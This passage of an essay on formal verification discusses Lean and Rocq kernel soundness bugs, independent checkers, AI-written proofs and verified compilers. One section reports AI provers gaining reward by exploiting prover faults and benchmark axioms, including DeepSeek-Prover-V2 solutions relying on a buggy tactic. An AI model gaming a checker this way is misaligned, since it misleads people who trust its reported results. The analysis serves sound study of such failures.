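4. It compares the exported statement with the trusted one, and the kernel checks the exported proof.

This blocks attacks that depend on running code beside the kernel, including Hulin's bug. It does not help against a bug that survives in the exported data. Two of the five soundness bugs in the 4.33.0 notes, including the Collatz bug, are of this kind. For these, an external checker such as nanoda offers additional protection, according to the notes.

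### The Kernel Arena

Writing a new external checker has become common enough that the Lean Kernel Arena has entries in Rust, Haskell, C#, COBOL, Fortran, TeX and x86 assembly. Its November table gives these results for all 36 entries:

| Result | Entries |
|---|---|
| Correct on all 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs | 11 |
| Accepted no invalid proof, but rejected or declined at least one test | 16 |
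| Accepted at least one invalid proof | 9 |

The fastest checker, nano-lean, rechecks the large Mathlib library in about one minute of processor time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel.

The Arena also turns old bugs into tests. One of them, "nested-unused-param", is based on the Collatz exploit, and only one of the 36 entries, metalean-fast, still accepted it in November. The suite had 49 invalid proofs when the Arena tested an experimental checker called sonanoda, and it now has 97. Because the tests are public, developers can correct their checkers until they pass every test, so a perfect score is better evidence about known bugs than about new ones.

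### Can one proof fool several kernels?

The usual argument for independent checkers is about probability, and it is a good one for honest mistakes. If two kernels have unrelated faults and each wrongly accepts one in a million mistaken proofs, only about one in a trillion gets past both.

This reasoning does not apply to somebody searching for a proof that both kernels will accept. An attacker needs one bug in each kernel and a way to use both in the same file, so a second kernel roughly doubles the work instead of multiplying it by a million. The Collatz bug made the combination easy because Lean's kernel ignored one position, which the attacker could fill with whatever would trigger nanoda's bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) attributes this to the nature of the bug. Most pairs of bugs would be harder to combine, because each kernel would also have to accept the part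 of the proof aimed at the other.

De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. The August bugs are less reassuring because Nanoda, a separate implementation in another language, also accepted the bogus proof that extracted data from a proof. One fault in the exported proof got past both kernels. Programmers who implement the same complicated rule can overlook the same case.

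Shared code makes this more likely. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, and sonanoda began as a copy of nanoda's code. In the Arena, con-leche, con-ron and con-agua are written in Lean, Rust and assembly, but they have identical scores and decline the same large file, which suggests a common design. Six entries, written in five languages, accept the same invalid proof about nested types. Counting checkers, or even the languages they are written in, therefore overstates how much independent evidence they provide.

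Independent checkers did catch other faults. Nanoda rejects both exploits of the cached comparisons. The overflowing counter did not affect it because it does not run on Lean's runtime, and wrong results from GMP would be caught by a checker that doesn't use that library. Paulson had known of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the original kernel missed. These are such cases, although OpenAI's models built the exploits deliberately, so nobody was relying on nanoda to discover them.

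*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between its writers, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof passes Comparator and experienced users need at least 48 hours to find that it is flawed. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or an error in the statement. Both expect AI to find more soundness bugs. Max expects one to escape notice because companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, which tends to produce models that cheat.

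Thomas thinks people can probably find an exploit by inspecting exported proofs in enough different ways. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. He is more worried about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, since a model can easily produce 100 million lines.

### Which bugs a correctness proof would have excluded

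A correctness proof rules out every fault in the code it covers, including faults nobody has thought of. Adding another checker only gives an attacker one more program to search for faults. The table compares the two defences on the bugs described above.

| Bug | Other checkers | What a proof would have to cover | Lean4Lean's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover variables | Comparator blocks it | Adding definitions | Not yet covered |
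| Unchecked label (Collatz) | Lean4Lean had it; old nanoda had a different bug | Nested inductive types | Not yet covered |
| Cached comparisons | Nanoda rejects both exploits | Generating recursors | Not yet covered |
| Data taken out of proofs | Nanoda accepted the false proof | Access to fields | Not yet covered |
| Overflowing counter | No effect on checkers outside Lean's runtime | The runtime | Outside its scope |
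| String function | Lean4Lean rejects proofs that run compiled code | The compiler and runtime | Outside its scope |

A finished proof that the kernel follows Lean's rules should have exposed the first four bugs, but none of them was in code that Lean4Lean's proof already covered. This is partly because complicated features are harder to verify and easier to get wrong. Carneiro has also not finished writing down the rules for inductive types, so nobody can yet prove that the code follows all of them.

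The cached comparisons show that the choice of specification matters too. Lean4Lean's specification for comparing expressions requires that a "yes" answer be correct under Lean's rules. Those rules allow a = c to follow from a = b and b = c, so the cached answers could meet the specification even though they depended on the order of the comparisons. The contradiction arose later, when the kernel relied on those answers while building a recursor, so a proof would have had to cover that step to reveal the problem.

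Rocq's verification has a similar gap, because MetaRocq's proof assumes that the guard checker is correct. The proof therefore could not have exposed either of the guard-checker bugs described above. HOL provers avoid both problems by deriving recursive types and functions outside the kernel, so Candle's developers did not have to verify kernel code for either.

Ruling out the faults in the last two rows requires a proof that extends below the source code. Lean4Lean and con-leche run on Lean's runtime, so even a complete proof about their functions does not rule out a fault like the overflowing counter. Candle's theorem covers the machine code, including the code that manages memory.

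Lean's developers have meanwhile added a safeguard that takes less work. Since August, the kernel has checked each recursor after generating it, including whether its computation rule gives a result of the right type. Breitner's lean-inductive-models takes a related approach, translating inductive types into simpler forms that a simpler kernel could check. Both methods check the output each time, so they can catch an error even though nobody has proved that the code that generates recursors is correct.

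## What a verified prover adds when AI writes the code and the proofs

An AI system can now write a program, a specification of what the program should do, and a proof that the program meets the specification. A kernel then accepts or rejects the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this work suits language models well. He wrote that it does not matter if they "hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

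In December 2025, Kleppmann described the proof checker as a small program that is itself verified. This was true of Milawa and Candle at the time, but not of the official kernels of Lean and Rocq.

### What the AI's honesty affects

Suppose a lift manufacturer asks an AI to write the control software and prove that the doors never open while the lift is moving. If the kernel is sound and runs correctly, it will accept only a proof that follows the rules of its logic, whatever the AI's motives. But the AI may also write the definition of "moving". If that definition counts a lift as moving only above 100 metres per second, the kernel will accept a valid proof even if the software lets the doors open at normal speeds.

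The manufacturer therefore has to read the specification but can skip the proof. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes a project that worked this way. L* reconstructs an unknown finite-state machine by querying its behaviour. People wrote the core of the program and its proofs, and Claude later added theorems that the reconstructed machine is correct, unique and as small as possible. Lean's kernel checked everything, so the human reviewers only had to confirm that the theorems expressed the intended properties.

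In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) contrasts a correctness proof with a bug report. Anyone can check a bug report by running the failing input it gives. A correctness proof makes a claim about every input, so a single mistake in a definition, the machine model or the prover can undermine the whole proof.

### When training rewards accepted proofs

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times and reinforces the behavior that was rewarded. If the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts a proof, the model gets the same reward for exploiting a bug in Lean as for proving the theorem.

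Suppose a model finds a valid proof of a hard theorem in 1 percent of its attempts and exploits a soundness bug in 0.1 percent. Then one in eleven accepted proofs relies on a bug. If the statement is false and the logic is sound, every accepted proof does. Honest users rarely run into such bugs because they start from an argument they believe and write it in ordinary ways. A training run makes far more attempts, many of them strange, and keeps the ones the prover accepts.

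*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a fault in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that could let the tactic `apply?` report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's usual check. At least three published solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this fault. A verified kernel would not have helped, because the fault bypassed the kernel.

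Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that such models will exploit any loophole that increases their reward, but they base this broad forecast on three proofs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. The two observations are compatible, because a model that is rewarded for using a faulty tactic can learn to use it without any plan to deceive.

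### lean-zip

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is, in words:

For any data smaller than 1 GB, compressing it and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

Two functions that left their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it doesn't show that lean-zip makes files smaller or that other programs can read its output. Further proofs cover parts of the compression format. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker can supply any file.

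Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported Lean's Collatz bug, describes his test of the lean-zip library in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early, then asked Claude to attack the program. Claude ran 16 fuzzers (programs that generate huge numbers of unusual inputs) for about 19 hours. In almost 106 million runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two other faults.

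The first was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, because each array needs some space for its own records. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 at 2⁶⁴. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes can claim to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of compressed data. The sum is then

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23.

The runtime reserves 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory. This heap overflow affected every version of Lean up to that time.

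The second fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, about which the agents had proved nothing. The parser reads a size recorded in the ZIP file and requests that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program. An attacker could use such files to keep a service offline (a denial-of-service attack).

The heap overflow belongs to the compiler and runtime part of the chain of trust. A verified runtime such as Jitawa would have prevented it, because Jitawa is proved either to behave as specified or to stop with an error message. The same ZIP file would still have stopped the program, since no computer has 2⁶⁴ bytes of memory to allocate.

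The parser fault belongs to the statement, the last place in the chain, because nobody had specified how the parser should treat a false size. A verified runtime would not have prevented this crash. CakeML's correctness theorem, for example, explicitly permits a program to run out of memory. To prevent the crash, somebody would have had to state and prove that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains. Verifying Lean's kernel would have prevented neither fault, since the proofs about lean-zip were valid.

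Claude, still unaware of the proofs, called the code "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed" and credited Lean's type system. The language would therefore give lean-zip some of its resistance to attack even without the theorems about compression.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented a much larger project, carried out with the company Theorem. It started from fuzz tests that already existed. Such a test passes arbitrary bytes to a library and reports a bug if the program crashes. Testing can try only a tiny share of the possibilities, since a 64 MB input has more than 500 million bits. The project turned each test into a claim about all inputs below that size:

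For every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude produced no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz tests in 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives their total length as about 180 million lines, while Keles mentions a billion. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

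The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler that produced it. They still have to trust Rocq's kernel and the models of the RISC-V processor and Linux. The models cover single-threaded programs that load no code from other files at run time.

A program proved never to crash can still give wrong answers. For example, lift software could pass this check and still open the doors between floors. The proofs also don't cover any part of a library that the tests never call. Where Claude had to repair the code first, the proof applies only to the repaired version.

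Users on other processors also need new proofs, because compiling a library for x86 or Arm produces different machine code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. His team published what they believe is the first such proof for a complete 64-bit x86 Linux program that includes the standard C library.

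Two smaller proofs in Anthropic's project covered more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. That proof can't show that the description itself is correct, so the project tested it by running more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the usual one. According to OpenNET, the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

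Keles welcomes proofs about machine code but considers the remaining trusted base "still huge". He wants people to say which property was verified instead of calling software "formally verified". For these libraries, that property is that they don't crash under the stated conditions.

A complete verified kernel for Rocq would be particularly valuable for a project with 180 million lines of proof, because nobody will review them. MetaRocq does not yet provide one, since its proofs assume that the guard checker is correct.

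### Faulty statements

AI developers measure how well their models prove theorems with sets of formal problems called benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, Lean could confirm a defect, such as a statement with a counterexample.

These figures are not error rates, because the 13 versions overlap, one problem can produce several findings, and many findings are harmless. Half of the 398 confirmed defects come from one benchmark, ProverBench, where the checks found 199 unsound axioms. If a file's axioms include the claim to be proved, a model can "solve" the problem by citing that axiom.

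Many of the other findings come from Lean's rule that every operation must return a value. Lean defines 2/0 as 0. For natural numbers it also defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different in Lean if a subtraction in it would give a negative result.

One problem in the CombiBench benchmark was about the smallest period of a sequence, the shortest distance after which the sequence repeats. Its formal version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period. Shifting a sequence by 0 places changes nothing, so 0 is a period of every sequence. The assumption can therefore never be true for a positive N, so any conclusion follows from it, and a kernel will correctly accept the proof.

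Faulty formal statements can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 problems with confirmed defects, and neither solved any. After people corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than the original problems raise scores instead, and repairing them in the ProofNet benchmark lowered the provers' scores.

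AI can help review statements, but its verdicts are unreliable. In the same study, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of known errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) cites results for newer models. Of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved as faithful, 17.9 percent were too weak. GPT-6 Sol approved no faulty statements, but it approved only about half of the good ones.

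Mickus and Petkevičius also examined an online campaign to find faster ways of multiplying large numbers. The campaign's website marked five of its ten main goals as proved. Three of those proofs established the full claim, but the other two covered only special cases with fixed numbers. In a separate session, an AI model produced 21 valid theorems without making progress on the theorem it was supposed to prove.

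Sometimes an AI's proof reveals an error in the formal statement. The AI system Aristotle solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems by proving a formal version that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the proof turned out to be trivial. A surprisingly easy proof of a hard problem is a good reason to reread the statement.

A correct formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They found that the two did not correspond. If the Lean statement expresses the theorem faithfully, the theorem is still proved, but Lean's acceptance is not evidence for the written argument. This matters to mathematicians who want to reuse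 that argument.

The amount of AI-written mathematics makes careful review difficult. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of which included some Lean code. According to Xena, nobody has yet systematically carried out the tests needed to interpret that code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to the specification and the model. They add that when an AI translates existing software into Lean to look for bugs, any proof is about the translation, which may differ from the software that runs.

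### From a verified program to machine code

A verified compiler would address the weakness that lean-zip exposed below its source code. Recent work on Dafny uses CakeML for this purpose. Dafny is a programming language in which each piece of code can have a contract that states what must hold before the code runs and what the code guarantees afterwards.

Dafny's verifier turns a program and its contract into logical formulas called verification conditions. Suppose the code is `x := x + 1` and the contract guarantees x > 5 at the end. Working backwards, the verifier replaces x by its new value, x + 1, so x + 1 > 5 must hold at the start. If the contract requires x ≥ 5 before the code runs, the verification condition is

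x ≥ 5 → x + 1 > 5

which is true for whole numbers. If the verifier forgot a condition, it could approve a program that breaks its contract. A compiler error could also make a correct program misbehave. Both of Dafny's tools have had soundness bugs.

Dafny usually translates a program into another language, such as C# or Rust, and relies on that language's own compiler for the rest. As Nezamabadi (2025), in *Baking for Dafny*, explains, users have to trust both steps. He began work on a translation to CakeML instead. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) then presented a generator of verification conditions and a compiler from Dafny to CakeML, both proved correct in HOL4. The guarantees pass through three stages:

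1. If all the verification conditions are true, the Dafny program meets its contract.
2. The CakeML program that the new compiler produces meets it too.
3. CakeML's own compiler preserves this guarantee down to machine code, apart from the exception for running out of memory.

The proofs cover only part of Dafny, including loops, arrays and methods that call each other. Within that part, the lift manufacturer could let an AI write both the program and the proofs of its verification conditions. The manufacturer would still have to read the contract and trust HOL4 and the processor model. But it would no longer have to trust Dafny's tools or an ordinary compiler, a need that a better kernel alone could not remove.

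### Whether AI makes verified kernels cheap

Con-leche is the clearest evidence that AI can speed up the verification of kernels. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. Breitner went on leave in July 2026, during which he pursued experimental ideas, and con-leche was part of Lean by mid-October. By comparison, Milawa and Jitawa together took about four person-years.

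The comparison makes con-leche look somewhat better than it should, because Claude could follow Carneiro's existing model of Lean, and con-leche's proof, unlike Milawa's, does not extend to machine code. Still, con-leche is the first checker for Lean with a complete consistency proof.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes another quick project, in which coding agents ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. Here too, the agents began with a finished design, since CompCert's developers had already worked out its definitions and proofs. Both cases show that AI can greatly speed up verification once people understand what to prove. They are weaker evidence about how much AI can speed up the verification of kernels whose theory is unsettled.

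Con-leche's theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a proof of False. The proof assumes that this set theory is consistent, so the result does not conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

De Moura reports that con-leche, although verified, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads and executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel. In November 2026, after Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. An AI had also written con-leche and the argument that it was consistent.

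People still have to check the statement of an AI-written soundness proof. The word "accepts" must refer to the program that actually runs, and "model" must have its usual meaning. Claude's formalisation of Gödel's theorem, described earlier, once contained a provability predicate that made the result easy and irrelevant. The same kind of error in a theorem about a kernel would be far more serious, because every later proof would depend on it.

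The theorem's assumptions need the same attention, because contradictory ones, like those in the CombiBench problem, would make the theorem worthless. The assumption in con-leche is about set theory, which mathematicians have long studied, but somebody must confirm that the formal version means what they think it means.

Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have made it accept a false theorem about con-leche, much as a flawed system could accept a flawed successor. Rechecking the proof with unrelated checkers reduces this risk.

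Con-leche's proof also does not cover Lean's compiler and runtime. To guard against faults in them, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura reasons that the same fault is very unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers and runtimes, so a user who runs both checkers is well protected against such faults. But both checkers rely on the same consistency proof, so an error in its statement or assumptions would affect them equally.
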